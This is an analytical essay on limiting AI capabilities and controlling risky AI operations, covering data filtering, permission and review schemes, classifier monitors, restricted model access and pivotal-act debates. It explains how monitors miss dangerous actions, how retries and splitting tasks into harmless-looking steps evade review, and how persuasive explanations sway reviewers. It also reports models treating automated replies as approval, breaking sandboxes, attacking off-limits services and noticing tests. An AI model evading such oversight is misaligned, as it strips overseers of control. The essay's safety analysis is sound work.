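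### Lowered skills in released models

Developers already filter the training data of some models they release. OpenAI filtered harmful content from the training data of an open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to company documentation quoted by Fortune (2025). Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind "Deep Ignorance", told Fortune that AI companies were "incredibly secretive" about such work. O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers had mentioned filtering by August 2025, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they measured success. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how much the filters had reduced the models' abilities.

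Hacking is a harder capability to leave out because it overlaps with ordinary programming. Anthropic tried to reduce hacking ability in Claude Opus 4.7, which it released on 16 April 2026. It had limited the release of a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of cybersecurity risks. Anthropic described Opus 4.7 as less advanced at hacking than Mythos Preview and said that during training "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning that it tried to lower the model's hacking skills more than its other skills.

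The wording is cautious. Bathgate's *We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities* reports as a claim that Anthropic used new techniques to reduce the skills, but a company can experiment with something that has little effect. The comparison with Mythos Preview doesn't settle whether the efforts worked, because Anthropic also described Opus 4.7 as less broadly capable, so it would probably have been worse at hacking anyway. Better evidence would come from comparing Opus 4.7 with a version trained in the same way but without these efforts. If the two were equally good at ordinary programming but Opus 4.7 was much worse at attacking systems, the efforts would have worked.

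Anthropic also released Opus 4.7 with safeguards against cybersecurity misuse, so it didn't rely only on reducing the model's skill. The statement is evidence that a major developer considered selectively reducing a capability worth trying in a commercial model, but not that anyone has managed it for hacking.

### Which skills can be separated

Specialist facts are the best candidates for removal. Knowledge of a particular virus comes from a small number of documents, and a model that lacks it can still write software or explain a contract. Filtering worked for biology, but in earlier experiments, filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the results differed because a model needs precise information to answer a question about virology but not to be rude.

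How easily a capability can be removed seems to depend less on the amount of training data about it than on how much it overlaps with the work the model is meant to do. Korean made up half of the bilingual model's training data, and Lee and colleagues could still remove it, because a model doesn't need Korean to write English. They had some success with skills as well as facts. The better unlearning method largely separated multiplication from addition, although the two are closely related. However, none of these experiments removed a broad skill from a model capable enough to use it for a long and complicated task.

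The ability to find software flaws is harder to leave out because it overlaps with the ability to repair them. A developer could filter out instructions for known attacks and collections of working attack code, but a capable model could use what it knows about repairs to work out an attack it never read about. Later training might also rebuild the skill if it rewards the model for getting past obstacles on a computer. A developer can probably make a model worse at carrying out complicated attacks, but is much less likely to succeed in making a good debugger that can't find weaknesses.

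Planning is even harder to separate, because nearly every long task requires it. A coding assistant that divides a week's work into steps, notices obstacles and finds ways around them has most of the planning ability it would need for an attack. Filtering information about weapons or networks out of its training data would limit what it could plan, but the assistant could still search across domains for a way to reach its goal. That kind of search is among the capabilities that filtering is least likely to remove.

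Chen and colleagues suggest the narrower approach of filtering out research papers that describe how an AI could deceive its developers or cheat in training. This might work for specific information, such as how a particular monitoring system operates, because a model without that information would have to discover the system's weaknesses itself. General skill at deception would be much harder to remove, since novels, histories and news reports are full of people deceiving one another.

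Persuasion presents the same problem on a larger scale. Advertisements and political speeches are easy to identify, but a model can also learn what convinces people from product reviews, letters and arguments on internet forums. Filtering out all of this would leave very little human writing to train on, and the model would understand its users much less well. Building a behaviorist genie would require removing even more text, because almost everything people write contains some evidence of how they think.

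## When a risky operation cannot be avoided

Developers probably can't filter cross-domain search out of a capable model, and some jobs require it. On the minimality page at LessWrong, Yudkowsky calls this search "a dangerous event, albeit a necessary one". His conditions are that it be rare, visible to the programmers, and positively permitted, and that operators validate it before the system continues.

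### An enzyme for recycling clothes

Suppose a company wants to use an enzyme to break down polyester from old clothes and reuse the ingredients. The enzyme has to work at 65°C, tolerate dyes and be cheap to produce. An AI system designs candidates, and laboratory staff make and test them.

| Ability | Does the job need it? |
|---|---|
| Predicting how a protein folds and reacts | Constantly |
| Knowing how the microbe that produces the enzyme grows | Often |
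| Knowing how the factory heats, stirs and filters | Often |
| Searching every field at once for a way to reach the goal | Occasionally |
| Recognising toxic proteins | Not for designing, but somebody has to check for them |
| Modelling particular members of staff | No |
| Breaking into computers or changing its own code | No |

The cross-domain search is the step that remains risky. Suppose the enzyme recovers only half as much material in the factory as in the laboratory. The cause could be the dyes, the stirring, the microbe or the way staff take samples, and a search confined to protein chemistry would miss most of these. A search across every field could find the cause, but it could also find that the easiest way to raise the reported yield is to take samples when the yield will look higher, or to word the progress reports so that the factory manager stops asking questions.

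The domaining rule in Yudkowsky's 2022 list reduces how often this happens. Under the rule, the system learns only what its task requires, keeps fields of knowledge separate and searches mostly within one of them. For example, while it designs a protein, it should not consult what it knows about the people who will review the design.

A company using a large language model could approximate this by giving each copy of the model its own documents and tools. But each copy would still have everything the model learned in training, so this would limit its permissions more than its cognition.

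### What each condition adds

Suppose the project has 10,000 subproblems, and domaining leaves 200 that need a cross-domain search. Each search has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing something disastrous, and reviewers catch 80% of the bad results. If $N$ is the number of searches, $p$ the risk of each and $c$ the share of bad results that reviewers catch, the remaining risk is roughly

$$R \approx N p (1-c) = 200 \times 0.0001 \times 0.2 = 0.4\%$$

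The table compares this with other arrangements. For larger numbers of searches it uses the exact formula for repeated risks.

| Cross-domain searches | Time per review | Total review time | Bad results caught | Remaining risk |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | none | none | 0% | 63% |
| 200 | none | none | 0% | 2.0% |
| 200 | 3 hours | 600 hours | 80% | 0.4% |
| 200 | 10 minutes | 33 hours | 20% | 1.6% |
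| 2,000 | 18 minutes | 600 hours | 20% | 15% |

All of these numbers are invented, including the effect of haste on the reviewers, but they illustrate why Yudkowsky puts rarity first. If the company has 600 hours for reviews, running ten times as many searches leaves a tenth of the time for each. The risk then rises by a factor of about 37 instead of ten, because the reviewers also catch less. With 200 searches, the hurried review is barely better than no review.

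The calculation also treats the searches as independent. If the system is misaligned, its bad results may all use the same trick, and a reviewer who misses the trick once will probably keep missing it.

Logging cross-domain searches is useful even if nobody stops any of them. If a system that made four a week suddenly makes 40, it has changed in some way, and programmers can use the log to find out why.

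Unlike validation, permission comes before the search, so refusing it prevents the dangerous thinking altogether. Permission must be explicit, and silence counts as a no. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as approval. The company should therefore keep the search tool locked until a named person unlocks it, rather than rely on the system to judge whether it has permission.

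But whoever grants permission can't judge a result that doesn't exist yet. Validating the result afterward can catch a bad answer to a reasonable question, though it can't undo the thinking that produced the answer. If the search has already built a detailed model of the reviewers, the result may be fitted to their blind spots.

### Taking the step out of the system's hands

Sometimes people can do the dangerous step themselves, which the 2022 list calls operator-looping. An engineer could work out whether the factory's problem lies in the chemistry or the stirring, then give the system a question within one field, so that it never has to search across fields.

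Operator-looping is slow. If an engineer needs two days for each of the 200 questions, the work takes 400 working days, compared with 75 for reviewing the system's answers at three hours each. Yudkowsky recommends operator-looping only where it doesn't slow the system so much that it becomes useless. The company might reserve it for, say, the 20 questions that involve how staff measure the yield, which would take 40 days. It also works only if people can understand the step well enough to do it.

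The list also recommends separate questioners, components that give a yes-or-no answer on whether a proposed solution is safe but take no part in producing solutions. Yudkowsky would allow them somewhat more cognitive power than the component that designs. For example, the designing component might look only one day ahead, while the questioner checks whether the design would have effects over the next year.

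In the enzyme project, a questioner could check designs for resemblance to known toxins. This check requires knowledge of toxins, but designing the enzymes doesn't, so the company can keep that knowledge in a component that only flags designs.

The questioner loses much of its value if the designer can use its answers as a guide. Suppose it misses 1% of harmful designs, and a designer submits 100 variants of a harmful one. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one variant passes is

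$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

The flags should therefore go to people, not back to the designer as a score. Some information will still reach the designer, because people will ask for another design when they reject one.

Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, already uses part of this idea. In its "auto mode", a classifier approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which keeps the agent from persuading it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic also gave the classifier the explanations and the output of the agent's tools, it did worse on a test of agents overstepping their instructions.

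Auto mode departs from Yudkowsky's rule by telling a blocked agent the reason and letting it try another way. Anthropic tells the agent to find a safer route and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and turns to the user where it can. In a test of 52 real dangerous actions, the classifier missed 17%. At that rate, an agent making three independent attempts would get a dangerous action through 43% of the time. Repeated attempts at the same action probably aren't independent, so this overstates the danger, but an agent with unlimited attempts would be much harder to stop.

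### Permits and second signatures

Oil platforms and chemical plants use a similar procedure, called a permit to work, for dangerous jobs such as welding near a fuel line. The permit specifies the job, the place, the people and the hours, and lists precautions such as closing a valve or testing the air for gas. A supervisor signs it before the work starts, and the workers hand it back when they finish.

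The procedure can fail when the paperwork doesn't reach the right people. On the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea in 1988, workers had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The night crew didn't know this and started the pump. Fuel leaked and exploded, and 167 people died in the disaster.

AI agents that delegate work create a similar problem. When one agent gives a task to another, the software treats the instruction as the user's message, so the task looks fully authorised even if the user never asked for it. Anthropic therefore checks the task at the handoff, while it is still possible to see that the first agent chose it. In the enzyme project, permission for one search should likewise specify the question, expire when the search ends, and not pass to other copies of the system.

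A two-person rule guards against a single careless or dishonest person. The US military's rule for nuclear weapons requires two authorised people who can each recognise an incorrect or unauthorised act by the other. A company that simply adds a second signature can easily overlook whether the signers are able to do this.

In the enzyme project, two reviewers who each independently catch 80% of bad results would together miss only 4%. The remaining risk would fall from 0.4% to 0.08%, but review would take 1,200 hours instead of 600. Two overloaded reviewers who each catch 20% would still miss 64%, so one careful reviewer is much better than two hurried ones. A chemist and a factory engineer would be a better pair than two chemists, who may both miss the same problems with factory sampling.

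### How well people review

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic had earlier reported 93%. Most of the requests were probably for harmless commands, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. It paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

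By this measure, the 20% catch rate assumed for overloaded reviewers in the enzyme example is slightly too high. If they caught 13.6% of bad results, the remaining risk would be about 1.7%.

Using the testers as well as the classifier would have raised the share of commands caught only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. That is about 5%, well below their overall rate, which suggests that some kinds of command were hard for both to catch.

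This study has serious limits. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose. Anthropic was also justifying a change to its product, which would look sensible only if its classifier did well. Most importantly, approving a command takes seconds and comes in the middle of other work, so we can learn little from the experiment about an engineer who spends three hours on one result and knows that the job is to find faults.

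People may review a whole plan differently from a single request. In Anthropic's usage data, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, compared with 3% of single requests. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't measure how many dangers they noticed, since they may often have rejected a plan because they wanted something else.

People also remove controls that interrupt them too often. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point switched off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely.

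Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People may choose different modes for different work, so auto mode's classifier didn't necessarily cause the difference. Still, the evidence favours automatic checks for the many routine actions and human review for the few important ones. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

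### Restricted access in 2026

AI developers also control risky operations by deciding who may use them. OpenAI planned to limit GPT-6 Astra's most powerful cybersecurity functions to a small group of trusted testers, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports.

The model has the skill either way. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, used attacks on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra succeeded at 63% of the easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

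Anthropic makes the same arrangement explicit by giving each version its own name. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as "two configurations" of one model. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos.

Anthropic replaced both with 5.2 versions in November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research and tasks such as writing attack code. Older models answer these requests instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. When Anthropic introduced this kind of handover in June, Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for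 general use* (2026). The handover therefore combines a limit on the stronger model's permissions with the weaker model's lack of capability.

The extra safeguards seem to affect ordinary users little. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. In early testing, Fable 5.2 also blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust. The drop in blocks can't confirm that they are, because either a more precise filter or a more lenient one would block fewer requests.

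The company designing the enzyme would probably have to apply for special access to use Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5.2, which may be more capable than the company needs. On a test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and the less capable Opus 5.5, without safeguards, scored 82.6%. The gap was wider on a test of rediscovering known security flaws, where Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% and Opus 5.5 scored 81.3%. If Opus 5.5 designs good enough enzymes and the company can get it without the biology restrictions, the minimality principle favours it, because the company would give up little useful skill and avoid more of the hacking skill it doesn't need. Designing an enzyme differs from designing a binding protein, so the company should first compare the models on its own work.

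OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two kinds of special access. With Daybreak Blue, approved defenders could use GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Removing those guardrails changes only what the model is allowed to do. Daybreak Red offers models with further training for security work, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, so it can also change what the models are able and inclined to do.

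In November OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for selected Daybreak Red customers. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes a safety test, based on the Hugging Face incident, in which the model gets a difficult assignment and is surrounded by other services that are easy to break into but off limits. Without any safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked an off-limits service in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor. OpenAI observed no such attacks when it added the instructions. OpenAI seems to have made the model less inclined to attack off-limits services without removing any of its hacking skill, since GPT-6 Cyber is at least roughly as skilled at hacking as Astra.

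OpenAI designed and ran this test itself, and the model might behave worse in situations less like the test. Anthropic reports a similar improvement in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. But the 5.2 models also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested, which is a reason to be careful about this improvement.

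These access programmes only partly meet Yudkowsky's conditions. Restricting the number of customers makes risky use rarer, and vetting them is a form of permission. By default, Anthropic also requires customers to let it keep Mythos data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which provides some visibility. However, a customer's permission covers many operations, whereas Yudkowsky wanted permission for each one. Nobody at the developer validates each result before the customer uses it.

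Anthropic's Claude Security comes closer to authorising an operation. Business customers can use Mythos 5.2 through it without joining the cybersecurity verification programme. The product scans code for flaws and tracks whether the customer has fixed them, so customers get the results of a dangerous skill without being able to use it freely.

Access is also widening. In October Anthropic expanded the verification programme to three levels of access, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). In November OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to every Daybreak Red customer and began giving more organisations and individual researchers early access to Astra under Daybreak Blue. This helps defenders, but each new customer adds accounts that an attacker could steal. None of these limits would help if someone stole the model itself.

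### How the controls fail

All of these controls depend on something recognising that an operation is risky. If the enzyme system labels a cross-domain search as routine chemistry, nobody reviews it. Let $f$ be the share of dangerous searches that reach the reviewers. The remaining risk becomes

$$R \approx N p (1 - f c)$$

If half of the dangerous searches go unlabelled, the risk is 1% even with perfect reviewers.

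An obvious response is to flag more operations, but this can overload the reviewers. Anthropic's classifier has two stages. The cautious first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the real dangerous ones. With a second stage that reconsiders the blocked actions, the false alarms fell to 0.4%, but the misses rose to 17%. These rates come from coding, but they can illustrate the problem if we apply them to the enzyme project's 10,000 subproblems:

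| Flagging | Items to review | Review time at 3 hours each | Risk if reviewers catch 80% | Risk if they catch 20% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cautious stage only | 1,020 | 3,060 hours | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Both stages | 205 | 615 hours | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The cautious version is slightly better if the reviewers maintain their 80% catch rate. But it gives them five times as much to read, nearly all of it harmless. If that makes their catch rate drop to 20%, the company has more than twice the risk it would have with the less cautious version.

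In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified an action as dangerous but misclassified it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed change without meaning that it could overwrite the project's history. Agents make similar mistakes about how much access a task needs. When somebody at Anthropic asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, auto mode stopped it as it tried to assign a role with full administrative control.

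A risky operation can also be split into subproblems that each look harmless. In the enzyme project, these include when to take samples, how to set the measuring instrument, and which faulty runs to discard. The system could give a defensible answer to each, but together the answers could lead to a reported yield that doesn't exist. Each subproblem belongs to a single field, so none would trigger a review.

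Auto mode handles some simple cases in which a risky action is split into steps. Its classifier treats a chain of commands as one action, and if the agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier judges what the program does. A plan spread over weeks and several agents is much harder to recognise, so the company should also have somebody review the whole project at intervals, including the parts that raised no flags. Restricted access has the same weakness, since a user could divide a forbidden project into requests that a filter allows, perhaps across several accounts.

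The hardest case is a result that the reviewers can't understand. Suppose the system proposes an enzyme that differs from a well-known one at five positions. There are $2^5 = 32$ ways to combine the old and new versions of those positions, so the laboratory could make them all and find out what each change does. If the enzyme differs at 150 positions, there are about $10^{45}$ combinations. Staff could still measure how fast it breaks down polyester and whether it survives the heat, but they couldn't work out why it has its shape or rule out every unwanted property.

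Yudkowsky warns against relying on an explanation written by the system. If nobody can follow the real reason for a design, an explanation meant to make the operators feel they understand it is a way of influencing them. He prefers a system that reasons in concepts close to the operators' own, so that they can inspect its reasoning directly. Where this isn't possible, the company can at least choose the enzyme with five changes if it works well enough, even if the one with 150 is faster.

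Sometimes only the incomprehensible design will do the job. The company then has to either give up the project or plan how to limit the damage if the design turns out to be harmful. One rule in the 2022 list is that the things a system designs should have off-switches too. For example, the enzyme could be designed to work only with an additive that the factory supplies, so any enzyme that escaped would soon stop working. This would protect people from an unnoticed hazard in the polyester-digesting activity, but not from an allergic reaction to the protein.

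## How little capability is enough

A company that can't make its enzyme safely can give up the project, and the worst result is leftover polyester waste. A developer of very capable AI systems can't remove a danger so easily, because other developers may carry on if it gives up. The most serious challenge to the minimality principle is therefore that a system limited enough to be safe may be too weak to affect what everyone else builds.

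Imagine five developers, each with a system that has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the rest. The chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

If one developer leaves out enough dangerous abilities to cut its own system's risk from 10% to 1%, the total risk falls only slightly, to 35%.

### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky argued that the first AI system should do one large thing that ends the danger from the others. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines a pivotal act as one that will make a large positive difference "a billion years later".

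The definition is strict because Arbital's editors expected people to stretch the term to cover whatever they already wanted to work on. Neither curing cancer nor making a billion dollars on the stock market counts, because the next AI project would be just as dangerous afterwards. One of the editors' examples is an AI that can only search for proofs of theorems chosen in advance. A checker verifies each proof and throws it away, so the operators learn only that the theorem is provable. This AI would be very safe and might help mathematicians, whose work might help AI researchers. But many other things help mathematicians, and there is no obvious theorem whose proof would save the world.

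The same page compares AI development to dealing cards until an ace turns up. A red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well, a black ace is one that turns out badly, and the other cards are lesser systems such as chess programs. If a shuffled deck has $R$ red aces and $B$ black ones, then

$$P(\text{first ace is red}) = \frac{R}{R+B}$$

Adding other cards, such as a thousand more voice assistants, doesn't change the odds, and neither does dealing more slowly. A pivotal act would greatly change the mix of aces, say from 10% red to 90%, or stop the dealing. Going from 50% to 51% would be "highly desirable, but not pivotal". The one careful developer among five is in roughly that position.

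The minimality principle needs a pivotal act because minimising danger is only useful when the AI has a task to perform. Without one, the safest "AI" is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, another of Arbital's examples. In the constrained choice described earlier, the pivotal act sets $q$, the level of performance that counts as good enough. Designers then have to find a pivotal act that lets them leave out many dangerous capabilities.

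Arbital's most detailed candidate uses a behaviorist genie, which barely models minds. The genie builds a machine that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. If a rival is six months behind, each researcher has 5,000 years to work on alignment. This would remove the time pressure, though they might still fail.

### Weak acts and limited ones

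In "AGI Ruin" (2022), Yudkowsky claimed that nobody had named a *weak* pivotal act, one that an AI could carry out while being too weak to be dangerous. The AI researcher Andrew Critch quotes the passage in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). Yudkowsky argues that rival groups don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the group trying to stop them. If existing human abilities were enough to stop the rivals, people could do it now, without AI. So the group needs a system that can work out something people couldn't, and Yudkowsky thinks no such system is weak enough to be safe.

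His example of a strong enough act is destroying every GPU, the kind of chip that trains most AI models. He later explained that he chose it to be frank about how frightening these acts are. He thought that having GPT-4 make scientifically literate arguments on Twitter would be "cool" but wouldn't stop a rival from destroying the world six months later.

The argument is a good reason to expect that weak acts are rare or don't exist, but it isn't a proof. It shows only that the AI must be better than people at something, which is also true of a chess engine. It also assumes that people can't stop the rivals now because they lack the ability. If they lack agreement instead, a change in public opinion could make the act possible without a stronger AI.

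The minimality principle doesn't require a weak act, so it holds even if Yudkowsky is right. The brain-scanning genie would be extremely dangerous if it had bad aims, because it could build molecular machines, but it would still lack the skill to manipulate its operators. Limiting a system this way makes the most sense when its job already requires a dangerous capability and its builders can't accept any additional danger.

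### One act or many

Critch agrees that there are no weak pivotal acts, but concludes that no single group should plan a strong one. He separates a pivotal *outcome* from the way people reach it. In his example, the internet becomes much more secure, and a network of devices stands ready to use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers that seem to be running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if many states and companies each designed, approved or installed a part.

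He thinks that merely intending to carry out a pivotal act does harm, years before anyone can carry one out. Suppose a laboratory plans to destroy everybody else's chips. Other laboratories will fear that it will destroy the world by mistake, and they will hurry to build AGI first. The laboratory also has to hire people who are willing to violate property laws and national borders. Its chief executive might then wonder whether one of them will leave with a copy of the AGI and use it against the company.

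Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Critch's alternative sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would control the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another commenter pointed out that such devices might need explosive warheads, so a false alarm could mean firing a missile into another country. A third worried that detection software complex enough to recognise a rogue AI would probably also be complex enough for the AI to hack.

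These are strong objections to the pulse network, but they don't answer Critch's case against planning a unilateral act. A laboratory that plans sabotage will alarm its rivals whether or not anybody has a better idea. Critch also claimed only that a shared process would be safer and more practical than a single act, not that it would succeed.

A shared process could also make the minimality principle easier to follow. One institution might need an AI that finds flaws in network software, and another might need one that designs tamper-resistant chips. Neither system would have to plan the whole transition, so the builders could leave more capabilities out of each.

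The same disagreement appears under *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a LessWrong post that objects to using the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years. One commenter argued that people rarely make complex systems safe through heroic acts. Firefighters might occasionally save a nuclear power station, but it is safe mostly because it has many layers of protection. The post's defenders answered that AGI would destroy the world by default, and that a collection of vaguely helpful plans might never end the danger. Layers work well in a power station because engineers know what each one has to stop. For layers to work for AI, each country or company would have to show which route to catastrophe its contribution blocks.

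### Who gives the orders

Even a group with a suitable plan has to decide how much of the work people will do. In a comment on Arbital's article on task-directed AI, Christiano argued that a system which needs people for every medium-term or long-term decision would soon become impractical. The work involved could grow exponentially, because people would need advice from AI systems to make those decisions, and the systems advising them would need human decisions too. If each decision requires ten smaller ones, there are 10,000 decisions four levels down.

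His alternative, the "pseudo-genie" described earlier, mostly predicts people's orders instead of asking for them. He claimed that only inaccurate predictions could add catastrophes. He also claimed, more strongly, that if the people involved behave sensibly, only a prediction that is *obviously and badly* wrong could add one. For example, he didn't expect the system to predict that he would order something that would predictably kill him. Avoiding that mistake doesn't require a full understanding of human values.

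Yudkowsky largely accepted the weaker claim but doubted that the predictions would be good enough. He imagined ten barrels that a person can look into and the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth contains white balls, but the AI predicts "red" again. To the person this is a terrible mistake, although the prediction followed sensibly from everything the AI had observed.

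He was more worried about small errors that accumulate. Suppose the person has a 1% chance of raising a vital objection in each round of orders. The best guess for any round is that they won't, which is right 99% of the time. Over 1,000 rounds, a real person would almost certainly object at least once, but a system that always acts on the most likely answer would never object. Consulting the real person in 1% of the rounds would give only about a 10% chance of catching an objection.

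The system could avoid this failure by choosing its answers at random according to their predicted probabilities, which would generate about ten objections in 1,000 rounds. But it would still need accurate probabilities, and rare objections are the hardest kind to learn from examples.

The pseudo-genie also creates a problem that neither of them spelled out. To replace people, it needs a good model of them, which a behaviorist genie lacks. Builders can save human labour by giving the system a capability that is better left out under the minimality principle. This is a poor trade for a single pivotal act that involves a few dozen large decisions, because people can make those themselves. Christiano's point about cost is much stronger for a company that makes millions of decisions a day, and competitors that skip the consultation will have an advantage.

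### Three proposals for useful but limited AI

Other writers have looked for ways to get most of the benefits of an AGI from systems that lack some part of one.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems would each do a bounded task instead of one agent doing everything. Some would develop new services, so the collection could grow to cover any task people wanted. AI research could also speed up without any system rewriting itself. Work on curing cancer, for example, would be split among systems that model cells, run experiments and compare research proposals, while people would decide how to spend the money and treat the patients.

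Drexler also suggests a way to strip unneeded knowledge from a system. Developers would have AI systems compete to write the shortest program that can still learn a wide range of test tasks, such as translating languages and designing spacecraft. Facts about history or geography make the program longer without helping it learn, so the competition removes them. The resulting program comes close to satisfying the minimality principle, but Drexler's method optimizes very hard for shortness, whereas Yudkowsky would rather have systems stop at an adequate answer.

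People could still combine the services into an agent. Drexler admits that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he thinks AGI will probably arrive "unless actively prevented". He hopes that services for security and advice will come first and help people manage AGI. Developers have also moved towards general models more than his account suggests. Mythos 5.2, for example, is good at both designing proteins and finding security flaws.

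*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing an AI system's goals rather than making the system narrower. The resulting "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions with probabilities, but it wouldn't act. It could help human scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and assist research on safer AI. To keep it from influencing events through its forecasts, people could ask it about an imagined world in which its answer has no effect.

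In July 2026, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, followed with a formal safety argument. It describes a system whose training data mostly records that a particular person made a claim, not that the claim is true. The system can then treat a boast or a threat as evidence about the speaker instead of learning to boast or threaten. Training also never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it.

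When the predictor serves as a guardrail, it compares the odds of a harm $H$ if an action $a$ goes ahead with the odds if the system does nothing. The system withholds the action if

$$\log\frac{P(H \mid a)}{1-P(H \mid a)} - \log\frac{P(H \mid \text{nothing})}{1-P(H \mid \text{nothing})} > \alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the amount of extra risk that people will accept. If an action raises the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the difference is about 2.3, so a guardrail with $\alpha = 1$ would stop it.

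Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about how training behaves, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. For the guardrail to let a catastrophe through, the predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and training doesn't directly reward that pattern. The paper gives requirements for preparing the data but not a finished method. The result doesn't cover people misusing an honest predictor, or mistakes such a predictor makes because it had too little data or computing power.

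The Scientist AI design takes nearly the opposite approach to the behaviorist genie. The system may model people, deception and dangerous agents in as much detail as it needs, because its safety depends on having no preference about the outcome. If the argument about training is wrong, builders would have a system with bad aims and an excellent understanding of its operators.

A good predictor also doesn't make the agent that consults it safe. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent handling an appeal to restore a video. The agent consulted SafePred, a different predictive guardrail, which returned a risk score of zero. The agent took this score as confirmation that it had met all the conditions for going ahead, and repeated the action it had already planned. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the Scientist AI with independent verification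 and operational controls, which would help with this kind of error.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argues in his essay "Keep the Future Human" (2025) that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that predicts protein structures is highly intelligent in one field but has little autonomy, and a self-driving car has autonomy but little generality. Such systems can be very useful without combining all three, so Aguirre wants governments to prevent the combination, partly by limiting the computing power that developers may use.

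Aguirre's proposal is easier to turn into a law than a list of dangerous thoughts would be, but autonomy isn't a fixed property of a model. A developer can train a general and intelligent model that only answers questions, and a customer can then make it autonomous by running it in a loop with tools and a goal. Regulators would therefore have to watch how people use models as well as how developers train them. The proposal also replaces the pivotal act with government enforcement, so it works only if enough governments take part.

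### Whether tools stay tools

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in "Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs" (2016) that developers will face constant pressure to loosen limits on autonomy. An agent can act without waiting for a person, which makes it faster and cheaper. It may also become more intelligent, because it can choose which data to learn from, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem. A developer that sells only tools would then lose to competitors on both price and quality.

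Coding assistants have largely followed this path. By default, Claude Code no longer asks users to approve each risky action. Even the Scientist AI, which was designed to avoid agency, is moving in this direction. LawZero, the organisation Bengio founded to develop it, describes agentic extensions as part of its current research. In Bengio's design, though, any agency is in separate code that people can audit, and the predictor has to approve that code's actions.

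General systems have also caught up with specialised ones in some fields. In 2024, Google DeepMind's specialised mathematics systems reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard.

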